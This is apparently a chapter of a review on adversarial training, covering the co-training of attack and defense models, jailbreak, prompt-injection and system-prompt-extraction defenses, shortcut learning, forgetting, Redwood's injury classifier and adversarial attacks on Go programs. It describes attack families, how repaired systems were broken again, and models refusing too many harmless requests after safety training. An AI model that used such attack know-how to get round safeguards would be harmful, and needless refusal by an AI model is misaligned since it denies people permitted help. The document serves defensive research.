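### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI's GPT-Red project combined the two halves of Guo and colleagues' work by training an attacker and its defenders at the same time. In one of the smaller trial runs, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. Failures moved within that single training run, but the defender also became more robust overall, at least against one kind of attack, because its resistance to a separate set of those attacks rose almost steadily.

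The team then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on tasks from datasets they had left out of training, and on agentic coding, which they had left out entirely. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case.

In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which were not part of its training. Fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better. The team describes robustness as "far from solved".

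### Attack styles left out of training

A harder test is to leave a whole attack style, such as one family of jailbreaks, out of training and see whether the model resists it anyway. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an attacker and training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They then tested the model on four standard sets of harmful prompts. DAN, the last in the table, contains jailbreaks unlike those the attacker had learned to write.

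| Test | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

The model improved on all four, but much less on DAN than on the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be because their attacker had settled on a narrow set of approaches, as Tava's attackers did. But a model that another research group trained with a different method gave harmful responses to only 10.3% of the DAN prompts. That model complied with fewer harmless requests on one test but more on another, so it did not resist DAN simply by refusing more often.

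Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't help if they are all alike, and it may do harm. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

Some studies have found much better results on unfamiliar styles. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts parts of a model's internal attention mechanism. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the defense rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised the average only to 96.6%. However, the defense also refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for needless refusals, and the high average could hide a weakness to one family of attacks.

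*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results. The researchers trained a detector to recognize attempts to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions, leaving out one of four attack families each time. On average, it caught 99.98% of the attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms. However, this was a separate detector, and its task is easier than that of a model that must also answer the user. The harmless prompts used for training and testing also came from the same pool, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that pool.

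*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows that ordinary testing can overstate how well classifiers detect malicious prompts from new datasets. The researchers used 18 datasets and compared ordinary testing with testing on a dataset left out of training, leaving out each dataset in turn. Ordinary testing overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points on AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. One reason is that datasets have recognizable quirks. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a classifier can do well in ordinary testing by learning which datasets contain attacks.

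Testing with a single unfamiliar style is not enough either, because defenses can rank differently against different attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard let through 3% of attempts from one family of attacks and about 19% from another. A second safeguard let through 75% from the first family and 7% from the second. The first family typically had 30 times as many tries per target, which probably explains the second safeguard's results but makes the first safeguard's even more surprising. A developer who tested with only one family could easily have picked the wrong safeguard.

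### What machine-written training attacks leave open

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on attacks that other models wrote. Guo and colleagues' results show that such training can help against attacks by people, at least on familiar tasks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a fixed collection that people had written for Dziemian and colleagues' competition. But neither result shows how well a model would do after training on failures that people found.

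People might provide better training data than an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. But people find far fewer failures than an automated attacker, which can supply a new attack at every step of training. Guo and colleagues' 127 workers made roughly 25,000 attempts against the retrained model, with and without the monitor, and succeeded on only about 50 tasks.

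The earlier question-answering and inference experiments compared adversarial examples with ordinary ones, all written by people, so they do not show whether human or machine attacks make better training data. A direct test would train one copy of a model on human attacks and another on the same number of machine attacks, then have new people attack both. A second test, giving each kind of attack the same budget, would show whether the variety of human attacks makes up for their cost.

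## How retraining can create failures or bring old ones back

In the earlier notation, a failure that retraining created belongs to $V_{t+1}$ but not to $V_t$, and the failure rate in use changes by

$$p(V_{t+1})-p(V_t)=p(V_{t+1}\setminus V_t)-p(V_t\setminus V_{t+1}),$$

the rate of new failures minus the rate of repaired ones.

Even copies of a model trained on the same data fail on somewhat different inputs, so a new failure may not be a side effect of the attackers' examples. To check, developers can retrain several copies of the old model on the attackers' examples and several on ordinary data. If only the copies trained on the attackers' examples show the new failure, those examples are the likely cause.

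### Surface features instead of rules

A retrained model may learn a shortcut, which means it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, if most of the collected attacks contain the word "override", a model can do well in training by refusing every message with that word. It will then refuse harmless messages that contain the word and miss attacks that don't. Models often learn several shortcuts at once, and suppressing one can make a model fail more often because of another.

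Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed this using images of a car against a background, with another object to the right. A model had to decide whether the car was an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both were misleading in only one image in 400.

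The researchers then used a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of images on which a model does worst. In one version, the method received labels only for the backgrounds, so it could correct only the background shortcut. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Training | Usual mix of images | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
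| Standard | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Background corrected | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Both corrected | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Correcting the background shortcut widened the accuracy gap for misleading objects from 11.3 to 26.9 points. The corrected model must have failed on at least 17% of the images with only a misleading object that the standard model ​got right, measured as a share of all such images. If all four combinations of background and object were equally common, the figures imply that overall accuracy would be about 75% both before and after the correction, so the failures would have moved without becoming rarer. Correcting both shortcuts would raise that average to about 84%.

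Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature casts a weighted vote. The answer is correct if

$$M = s_{\text{car}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

is positive, where $s_{\text{car}}$ is the weight of the car's real features and each $s_j$ is the weight of a shortcut. As an invented example, let the car have a weight of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5.

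| Image | $M$ before the repair | $M$ with the background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Only background misleading | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Only object misleading | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Both misleading | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The repair creates failures in the middle row, even though the object has no more weight than before, because the background no longer offsets a misleading object. In this simple model, removing a shortcut never worsens performance on the worst group of images. Developers can also stop once the car's real features outweigh the remaining shortcuts.

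Alavi found the same pattern in image-recognition networks. In one test with eight shortcuts, training against four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. But this training altered every image to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. When only half the training examples were altered in simulations of the simple model, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Developers who add a few thousand failures to a much larger dataset may therefore see smaller benefits and smaller losses.

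Language models can learn shortcuts from safety training too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train a model to resist prompt injection. In the training data for such defenses, the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt. When given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, the original Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. This rose to 90% after StruQ training and 34% after SecAlign training, although both trained versions refused the first question no more than 6% of the time.

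Testers can reveal a shortcut by changing the suspected feature without changing the meaning. Li, Yu and colleagues did this with filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. One filter, ProtectAIv2, flagged 53.9% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, but only 23.8% once the researchers removed those words. Another, Deepset, flagged 87.6% with the words and 86.7% without them, so something else must have caused most of its errors.

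There is little evidence that training on failures found by people teaches models new shortcuts. In Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment, the attackers' statements contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer than ordinary statements did. But the word "not" appeared in 9.8% of the offensive messages from Dinan and colleagues' third round, compared with 2.8% of those that people wrote without a classifier to fool. A classifier could learn to treat "not" as a sign that a message is offensive, but their tests don't show whether this one did.

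### More errors on harmless inputs

Retraining on missed attacks can also make a model too suspicious. Dinan and colleagues tested each of their classifiers on the original kind of data, Wikipedia comments. Between the first classifier and the one retrained three times, recall, the share of offensive messages caught, rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The number of false alarms follows from

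$$\text{false alarms}=\text{offensive messages caught}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The table shows what the results mean for 1,000 offensive messages, which in this test came with roughly 9,000 safe ones.

| Classifier | Offensive messages caught | Offensive messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 815 | 185 | 141 |
| Retrained once | 843 | 157 | 230 |
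| Retrained twice | 854 | 146 | 311 |
| Retrained three times | 861 | 139 | 346 |
| Control, trained on ordinary offensive messages | 820 | 180 | 178 |

After three rounds, the classifier caught about 45 more offensive messages but also wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones, and its total errors rose by about half. That trade is worthwhile only if missing an offensive message is more than about four and a half times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

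The control classifier was trained on the same number of new offensive messages, but the people who wrote them had no classifier to fool. It raised only about 37 more false alarms than the original classifier, so adding offensive messages does not explain most of the increase. A change in the definition of "offensive" doesn't explain it either, because the writers of both sets had the same definition.

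The most likely explanation is that nobody wrote harmless messages that resembled the attacks. Attackers submitted only messages they considered offensive, and the new safe examples came from ordinary friendly conversations. Part of the increase in false alarms may also come from the final step of training, when the researchers used each retrained classifier's success at detecting the new attacks to adjust how readily it gave a warning. Comparing the classifiers' false alarms at equal recall would show how much this adjustment contributed.

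This is the most direct evidence that training on human-written attacks can move errors to harmless inputs, but it comes from only one series of classifiers. The shift is also avoidable. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write both hateful and harmless entries, and their model wrongly flagged fewer harmless entries in later rounds.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects on prompts much closer to each failure. They collected 400 prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from eight open language models, 50 for each model. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the structure of the original request, and the other five reused its harmful words in a harmless question.

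The researchers then tried four repair methods that change a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. One, AST, pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, and the other three are designed to be more selective. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU |
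|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score but made it refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours it had previously answered. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this. The damage varied with the model and the method. With AlphaSteer, the small Qwen model refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the neighbours, down from 98.6%.

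AlphaSteer rarely made Llama refuse a harmless question because of its words, but often did because of its structure. These results don't show how much damage retraining would do, since Canesse and colleagues changed the models in a different way and used machine-written neighbours. But the same test would work after retraining. People could write harmless neighbours for each repaired failure, and developers could compare refusals before and after the repair. Developers could train on some of these neighbours, as Guo and colleagues did with harmless requests that looked forbidden, and keep the rest for testing.

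### Later training that undoes repairs

Training a model on new material can make it worse at something it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, one after another, in all six possible orders. The tasks were writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. By the end of training, both models complied with more harmful requests than before. The size of the increase depended on the order, and much of the variation appeared after the last task.

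A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each new stage of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked suspicious. In three of the task orders, they compared two ways of using the safety examples. One trained the model to give the safe responses supplied with the examples. The other, distillation, trained it to keep its predictions on those examples close to the original model's. The table shows the average changes for Mistral, relative to the model before any of this training.

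| Use of the old examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the supplied responses | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Distillation | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Training on the supplied responses made the model refuse many more suspicious-looking requests than it originally had, including harmless ones from a deliberately difficult test. Distillation kept the model much closer to its original behavior. This is useful if the original model behaved well, but it can also preserve failures that developers want to remove. Scores on the three tasks were similar with or without replay, so they would not have revealed the extra refusals.

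Forgetting can also happen when developers train on one kind of attack after another. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained a model on nine kinds of prompt injection in sequence and measured retention with a standard score called backward transfer. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of attacks of kind $j$ that the model resists after training on kind $i$, and $T$ is the number of kinds, the score is

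$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}(m_{T,j}-m_{j,j}).$$

The score is the average change in the model's resistance to each kind, measured from just after it learned that kind to the end of training. Suppose that, of three kinds, resistance to one falls from 95% to 75%, resistance to another rises from 70% to 90%, and resistance to the third stays the same. The score is zero, even though the model has lost a good deal of its protection against the first kind. Developers therefore need the separate results as well as the average.

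Sood and colleagues also replayed old attacks more often the worse the current model handled them. They measured this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to a safe and an unsafe response to each attack. Their method scored 0.119 higher on backward transfer than the strongest of the other defenses they tested. But those defenses also trained or filtered differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing attacks this way.

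*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes two alternatives to replay: updating only some of a model's parameters, and penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for its earlier abilities. Neither replay nor these alternatives normally come with a formal guarantee, so developers also need regression tests, which rerun old failures after every update. If an old failure is also in the replay data, the model may pass the test only because it has memorized that failure. A stricter test would reserve some failures of each kind for testing and add new variants of the ones used for replay. It should also include harmless requests that the model used to answer.

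These experiments are good evidence that language models forget, but they don't test retraining on failures that people found. The best evidence on that is more encouraging. Dinan and colleagues kept all their old data in every round, and their classifiers mostly kept their earlier improvements. For example, the classifiers caught 57% of round-2 test attacks before the next retraining and 59% after it. The researchers didn't try leaving the old data out, so their results don't show how much the classifiers would have forgotten without it.

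### Protection against one attack at the expense of another

Replay can't solve the problem if two kinds of protection conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can happen, using an invented task in which the correct answer $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals $y$. Each of $d$ weak features equals $y\eta$ plus random noise, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. A single weak feature gives little information about $y$, but together they give more, because their sum averages $yd\eta=y\alpha\sqrt d$.

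One attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to reverse all the weak features on average but too little to reverse the strong one when $d$ is large. Another can change the features by a total of 2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% against the two attackers, the same rate as always giving the same answer.

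The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a model trained against slight changes to every pixel was 71.0% accurate under that attack. Another model, trained against larger changes to fewer pixels, was 66.2% accurate under its own attack. Without this conflict, a single model could reach 66.2% even when the attacker chose the worse of the two attacks for each image. The best model trained on both attacks reached 61.1% against such an attacker, compared with 16.4% for the first model and 53.1% for the second.

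Attackers could also combine methods. A model trained against both pixel changes and small rotations or shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one method for each image, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them.

Later work tried to reduce these losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes training that searches across several kinds of change for the most damaging one. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studied models that face new attacks over time. Simply training on each new attack weakened resistance to earlier ones. Penalizing large changes in the model's output scores under attack helped it resist both old and new attacks.

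To tell a real conflict from forgetting, developers can train a separate model on each kind of attack and another on all of them together, with the same number of examples of each kind. If the combined model does worse than the separate ones, forgetting can't be the reason, because it learned all the attacks at the same time. Training a larger combined model would then show whether the first one was too small.

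Human-written text shows little sign of such a conflict. When Kirk and colleagues retrained their hate-speech model on attacks with emoji, its score on earlier text barely changed. However, emoji may be an easy case, because a model can learn what they mean without changing how it reads words.

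## Searching again after the repair: an injury classifier and Go programs

Two projects searched especially hard for failures that remained after a repair. One studied a filter meant to keep injuries out of short stories, and the other studied programs that play the board game Go better than any human. In both, retraining blocked most of the old attacks, but attackers who searched again still found failures, most of which had probably existed before the repair.

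### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers had in mind future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and wanted to see whether adversarial training could make a system that almost never fails, even under attack. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose an injury in a story. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any person or animal. Injury meant any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

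The researchers trained a second model, a classifier, to score how likely each new sentence was to introduce an injury, without changing the model that wrote the stories. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times. Because the system could retry, the researchers could lower the threshold to about 0.2%, which was as low as they could go without making the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time.

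The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labeled story excerpts. The researchers then collected three kinds of attack, each an excerpt that contained an injury but got a low score:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, watching the score change as they typed.
- GPT-3, a language model, reworded earlier examples. People labeled the versions that got past the classifier, which added 12,514 examples.
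- Contractors edited existing excerpts with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904 examples. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, with the ones that lowered it most at the top.

These totals include some harmless excerpts, since people did not always confirm an injury. After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed ordinary examples to make room for the new ones, so a later classifier could not do better just because it had more data.

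### Twice as much work per failure

Contractors then used the tool to attack all four classifiers at the strict threshold. The original classifier, which was not retrained, served as the control. Each contractor received the classifiers in random order, switched to a different one each day, and did not know which one it was. The researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of failures that other people confirmed. In a smaller experiment, they compared attacks with and without the tool.

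| Classifier | Minutes per failure, with tool | Minutes per failure, without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 (12–14) | 20 (16–24) |
| Retrained on all three kinds of attack | 26 (24–29) | 44 (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Retraining roughly doubled the time people needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But people with the tool needed only six minutes more to break the retrained classifier than people without it needed to break the original. An attacker with better tools could therefore undo most of the gain from retraining.

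Failures in the retrained classifier were still cheap to find. In its first account of the project, in May 2022, Redwood Research estimated that finding a failure in the original classifier cost about $8 with the tool. At the same hourly cost, finding one in the retrained classifier would cost about $16. Finding one in the original by labeling random story endings would have cost about $10,000.

The researchers also ran each set of attacks on the other classifiers. The final classifier caught most of the attacks designed for earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures existed before the retraining.

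The failures that contractors found in the retrained classifier also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures of each classifier without knowing which one each came from. The worst failure of the original classifier referred to a character's missing hand, while the worst of the retrained one showed a dead woman seeing her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he had died too.

However, many of the failures were debatable. Two labelers disagreed on about 10% of the attacks, compared with 0.4% of ordinary excerpts. Labelers also could not answer "unsure" in the final tests, because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them, so some borderline cases counted as injuries. The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to find any failure, including a debatable one, and is a poor guide to how long a clear one would take.

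### No measurable gain on ordinary stories

To measure failures on ordinary text, the researchers labeled 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 introduced an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless excerpts rejected | Estimated injuries after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| With attacks written by hand | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
| Also with reworded attacks | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
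| Also with tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

The last column estimates how often the whole system would still produce an injury, counting the extra attempts it makes when the classifier rejects a sentence. The 95% intervals for all four estimates reach zero, so the differences between them mean very little. With only two or three misses per classifier, the test could not have detected even a substantial improvement.

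About 2.4% of the unfiltered endings introduced an injury, so the original classifier had already reduced the rate roughly 800-fold. Ordinary training and a strict threshold produced nearly all of the classifier's reliability on ordinary stories, and retraining on attacks did not measurably help or hurt. The final classifier did not reject more harmless text than the original, whereas Dinan and colleagues' classifiers did after retraining.

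The original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, but only one of these was the same. The final classifier caught a reference to a dead character that the original had missed, but accepted a remark that someone hadn't looked well, which the original had rejected. Different random choices in training could easily have caused this swap, and the second case was ambiguous.

### Redwood's second assessment

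By August 2022, Ziegler was less enthusiastic, telling Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the project had probably made little progress against some other kinds of attack. A month later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the work "fell well short" of its aim and that the tone of the first account had been too positive.

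By then, someone on the team had spent around 40 minutes using the tool to write a story ending that plainly described a character's violent death. The classifier gave it a score of 0.10%, low enough to pass the strict threshold. The final version of the paper includes a similar example that took a researcher about an hour. A skilled person could therefore still find clear failures, although the contractors mostly found borderline ones.

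The team thought this was partly due to the contractors' instructions, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable, so the classifier trained on few of the blatant failures that mattered most. Redwood Research suggested rewarding people for finding the worst failures instead.

The researchers also updated the injury classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using simple tactics that worked. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to look for other tactics, as Wallace and colleagues' daily retraining did in the 20-round experiment.

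The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. That would make it more cautious about similar attacks without making it better at noticing injuries. The results on ordinary text fit this explanation, since neither the misses nor the false alarms changed much, but they would also fit a real improvement limited to unusual stories. Attacks made without the tool also took more effort after retraining, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the classifier had trained on handwritten attacks too.

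A follow-up test partly supports this suspicion. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks held out from training, though most contained injuries. Retraining seems to have raised the scores of such attacks just enough to cross the stricter threshold, but the classifier still rated nearly all of them as more likely harmless than not.

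The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and may not have understood some of the stories. Replying to a reader who thought a doubling of effort was disappointing, Ziegler agreed that the model's limited ability had held back the improvement, and added that 4,900 examples were not many for a model of that size. A larger model would probably have done better for reasons largely unrelated to retraining on attacks. The team therefore concluded that near-perfect reliability is not easy to achieve, but that their results were little evidence of whether a better-run project could achieve it.

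### A weakness in Go programs

Go programs allow a stricter test of repair because lack of skill can't explain their failures. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available program when these studies began, learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of searching is measured in "visits". By late 2023, KataGo was stronger than any human even when limited to 64 visits per move.

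*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker program that learned to beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs without help from a computer.

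In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. They chose Go because it should be a favorable case for repair. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to label examples or settle disagreements about them. Self-play supplies new training games without human work. An attacker can only make legal moves, which are far more limited than the texts someone could send to a chatbot. Resisting attacks need not conflict with ordinary performance, since both mean winning games. Finally, the developers had a clear target, because people can easily understand the cyclic attack and explain to beginners how to counter it.

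The attackers also had advantages. They could query the program's neural network as often as they liked, and play as many games as their resources allowed against a copy that never changed.

### Three defenses and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer built the first defense. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, initially 0.08%, started from positions based on the cyclic attack. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the researchers' results.

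For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo on games, 18% of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the repaired program.

The third defense was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognizing that a long chain of stones forms a ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players.

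The table shows how often new attackers beat each program. The last column gives the computing time spent training each attacker beyond its starting point, in days on one V100 graphics processor. Most attackers started from an earlier attacker, so training them from scratch would take more computing time.

| Program attacked | Attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Added training (GPU-days) |
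|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | – | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 1,697 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 293 |
| KataGo after nine repairs | Cyclic, ninth attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 1,005 |
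| KataGo after nine repairs | Cyclic, separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 1,237 |
| KataGo after nine repairs | Cyclic, second separate attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 211 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 409 |

All three defenses failed against new attackers, but the two that used retraining worked well against attacks the program had already encountered. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 version to the training games. By May, the cyclic attacker's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which beat the May version more often than the previous one had beaten the December version. Its additional training used less than 1% of the computing time that had gone into KataGo,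 or 9% when the training of the earlier attackers it was built from is included.

As with Google's Gemini models, replaying only the earlier attacks would have made the repaired system look much safer than it was.

Repairing known failures also took much less compute than finding new ones in the nine-round series. All nine repairs took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Earlier repairs lasted, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. With at least 16 visits, the final program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it rarely won every game, even though these attackers played badly by normal standards.

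The repairs also weakened the program in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the version with nine repairs when each used 4,096 visits. The repaired program was still far stronger than any human, so most users would hardly notice the difference.

### How much harder the programs became to attack

A separate attacker gives the best indication of how much the nine rounds of repair achieved, because it did not train against any of the intermediate versions. It started from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before that attacker had discovered the cyclic strategy. After about 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games against the repaired program at a search level of 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo.

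They did help when the program searched more. The separate attacker's progress stalled, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to win at high levels of search once it found the cyclic strategy. But the ninth attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the program still had many failures at high levels of search that the separate attacker had not found.

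The amount of training needed to attack the official KataGo did not rise steadily with repeated repairs either. Successive cyclic attackers needed about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days of additional training. The comparison is imprecise because the attackers started from different points and followed different training schedules. Tseng and colleagues think the second attacker may have been slow partly because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

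The effort a person needed to copy the attacks also varied. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the programs' games and tried to copy their attacks without computer help.

| Attack copied | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attack trained against the December 2023 version | KataGo, December 2023, 512 visits | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring | KataGo, December 2023, 4,096 visits | Won on the third attempt |
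| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | Won at 1 visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 |
| Cyclic attack on the vision transformer | Vision transformer, 65,536 visits | Won, with less difficulty than the others |

Retraining made some forms of the attack quite hard for a person to carry out, but a slightly different form was much easier, even though KataGo had more time to search. The difficulty of one known attack is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the easiest one.

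### Old failures in new forms

Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic, but they differed in the size and position of the ring, and especially in the shape of the group inside it. A person who can counter one form can almost certainly counter the rest. KataGo learned to resist particular forms without learning the general idea, so each repair protected it against only some cyclic attacks.

The similarity might have come from the way the search was done, because most of the new attackers began as copies of earlier cyclic ones. But the separate attacker had not learned the cyclic strategy before it began training against the repaired program, and it still arrived at one. Another attacker with the same starting point found the gift attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones and the rules then forbid the move it needs to take one back. Cyclic failures therefore seem to be especially common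 or easy to find, but they are not the only ones.

There is good evidence that the repairs did not create most of these failures. The ninth attacker in the series beat every earlier version of the program, including the one from before the first repair. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against. The vision transformer, which had received no repairs, lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original, unmodified attacker. These losses also make convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn what makes a ring vulnerable.

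The origin of the gift failure is less certain. KataGo's developer found that older versions also misjudged the positions in which the gift attack works, so later training may not have created the weakness. The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 version, but probably only because it had learned to steer one particular version into those positions. When an attack takes many steps, its failure against an older model is weaker evidence that the weakness is new, because the older model may respond differently before the critical moment.

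*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the first attack, raised two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or there might always be another exploit, however many problems its developers fixed. The later results fit neither exactly. Most of the attacks exploited a single weakness that people can describe in a sentence, but the training method repaired it one small piece at a time.

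### Two measures of attacker effort

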